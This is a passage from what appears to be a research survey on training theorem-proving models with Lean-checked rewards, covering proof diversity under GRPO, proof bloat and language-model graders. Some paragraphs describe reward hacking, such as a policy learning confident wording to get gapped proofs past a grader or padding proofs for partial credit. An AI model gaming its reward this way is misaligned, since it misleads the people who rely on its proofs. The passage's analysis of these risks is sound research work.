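A policy's proofs can become more alike for reasons unrelated to how easily an argument can be formalized in Lean. *Rewarding the Unlikely* examines this in a model that writes Lean code directly, so there are no errors from translating informal proofs. The model, an early DeepSeek prover, was trained with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each.

Training made the model much better at proving new theorems in up to 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts it solved fewer than before training. To find out why, the researchers ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by how likely the original model was to write them. GRPO usually raised the probability of the likely proofs, but almost never that of the rarest ones. The number of distinct proofs that the model produced at each training step also fell steadily.

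The same bias appeared in a toy task with 128 possible actions and no mathematics, so it seems to come from the training method. A drop in colouring proofs during a Lean-rewarded run would therefore not be enough to show that the checker was the cause. The experiment needs a second run with the same training method and a different reward.

The two effects could also reinforce each other. If Lean accepts the formalizer's version of only one colouring proof in 20, colouring proofs will be rare among the rewarded proofs. If the policy is also unlikely to write the particular proof that succeeds, GRPO may do little to encourage it.

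The remedy proposed in *Rewarding the Unlikely* is to reduce the reward for proofs that the model is already most likely to generate. The most likely proof in a group receives 0.75 instead of 1 if it is correct, and less likely correct proofs receive progressively more, up to almost 1. With this change and two updates per batch instead of one, the model solved 8,065 of the training theorems during the run, compared with 7,860 under standard GRPO and 7,707 with no training. The number of distinct proofs fell at first but later recovered.

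This remedy would only partly help informal proofs. A correct proof that Lean rejects still earns 0, however rare it is. The method also measures the probability of a proof's exact text, so a long-winded version of a common argument can count as unlikely. Counting distinct proofs can overstate the variety of styles, since two proofs with the same idea may differ only in their tactics. The researchers did not test models that reason at length before answering, as most current provers do.

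Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProofOptimizer* that provers rewarded only for correctness write needlessly long and convoluted code. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO is 4,357 lines long, 16 times the length of its informal version.

Some of that length is unavoidable in Lean. To remove the rest, Gu and colleagues trained models to shorten proofs, using Lean to check that each shorter version still compiled. Repeated shortening cut proofs of miniF2F problems by 87% on average, proofs of PutnamBench problems by 57%, and Seed-Prover's 2025 IMO proofs by 49%. Much of the original code was therefore unnecessary, but a proof half as long as Seed-Prover's would still be about eight times as long as the informal one.

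This shows that pass-or-fail rewards allow bloated proofs, but not that they cause them, because Gu and colleagues did not track proof length during training. Shorter proofs are also not always better, since a single call to `simp` or `omega` is as short as a Lean proof can be but may explain nothing. A reward for brevity could therefore push a policy even further towards automated tactics.

Gu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in one stage of training, with the fraction of a proof removed as the reward. On miniF2F, a single attempt then shortened proofs by 63.6% on average, up from 45.1%, but the best of 32 attempts hardly improved, from 70.6% to 70.9%. On PutnamBench, the best of 32 fell from 24.7% to 21.1%. Gu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the attempts becoming more alike.

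### When formalization improves an argument

Defenders of Lean-based rewards can accept that training changes the style of proofs and still think the change is worthwhile. The best evidence is Chen and colleagues' work on structured steps, in which the model learned to write out small inferences that a prover could check, and its reasoning became sounder as a result. A mathematician might find such a proof tedious, but correctness matters more than elegance.

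Writing Lean made models abandon some valid proofs, but it can also expose mistakes. On a FATE-X problem about groups of order 1,785, R1 counted the elements of a group but left out those whose order is not a prime. It found the omission when it tried to express the count in Lean, and corrected the informal argument. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' verifier did better on most tests when it learned from Lean-based labels than from human ones, which is further evidence that formal checks can provide useful information about informal proofs.

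Lean can catch mistakes that a reader would miss. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to show by counting elements that no group of order 396 is simple. It assumed that 99 subgroups of order 4 would contain 99 × 3 = 297 different elements besides the identity. That is true only if no two of the subgroups share any of those elements, and proving this is a difficult and important part of the problem. The multiplication looks harmless in prose, but a faithful Lean proof could not go further until the model had shown that the subgroups share only the identity.

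To show that x^i − y^j generates a prime ideal when i and j have no common factor, DeepSeek-V3 cited the polynomial's irreducibility as a known result, but proving irreducibility is the main part of the problem. A policy that learns to stop leaving such gaps has improved, even if its proofs become longer and easier to formalize.

Better formalizers should also reduce the bias. In the invented example of two styles, training stops favouring computation once the checker accepts about 53% of correct insightful proofs, while accepting 80% of correct computational ones. GPT-6 Astra's 82% on AutoformBench suggests that the best systems can formalize far more than the models in the early studies, although they cost too much for most training runs. The bias would remain if formalizers improved fastest on the computational proofs they already handle well.

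Partial credit is another possible improvement. Kim and Yun score each tactic in a failed Lean proof, treating those before the first error differently from those after it. When they used these scores to train a prover called STP-Lean, its pass@64 on miniF2F rose from 56.7% to 59.2%, while its result on ProofNet hardly changed. Their model wrote Lean without natural-language reasoning. If a pipeline did the same for informal proofs, an argument whose translation failed at the eighth step could keep some credit for the first seven. But a tactic can be valid without helping to finish the proof, so partial credit might also encourage padding.

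### Grading the prose instead

Developers can avoid formalization by having a language model grade the informal proof. DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 this way, using the grades as the reward. Such a grader can accept a colouring argument or an appeal to symmetry without finding the right Mathlib lemma, so there is no obvious reason it would favour calculations.

The main danger is that the grader will accept flawed proofs rather than reject correct ones. It might accept the unproved claim about the 99 subgroups, for instance, or V3's "known result". Training makes this worse because it reinforces whatever earns a reward. If confident wording helps a proof with a gap get past the grader, the policy can learn to write confidently instead of filling the gap. Such wording can't affect Lean's kernel, but it can influence the formalizer and the model that compares the two proofs.

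Language-model graders also reject correct proofs. In Wang and colleagues' olympiad test, GPT-5.4 alone rejected 22% of the correct proofs and accepted 4% of the flawed ones, so correct proofs were accepted at a rate about 74 percentage points higher. In the LeanPRM sample, the gap is about 72 points if Lean accepted no flawed proofs. The two sets of proofs are too different to show which method is better, but the results do show that a prose grader isn't necessarily more lenient.

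Averages like these can't show whether Lean or a language-model grader favours some styles of proof over others. A grader may accept familiar proofs more often than unusual ones, or long explanations more often than short ones. Developers who replace Lean with a grader would still have to measure its acceptance rate for each style.
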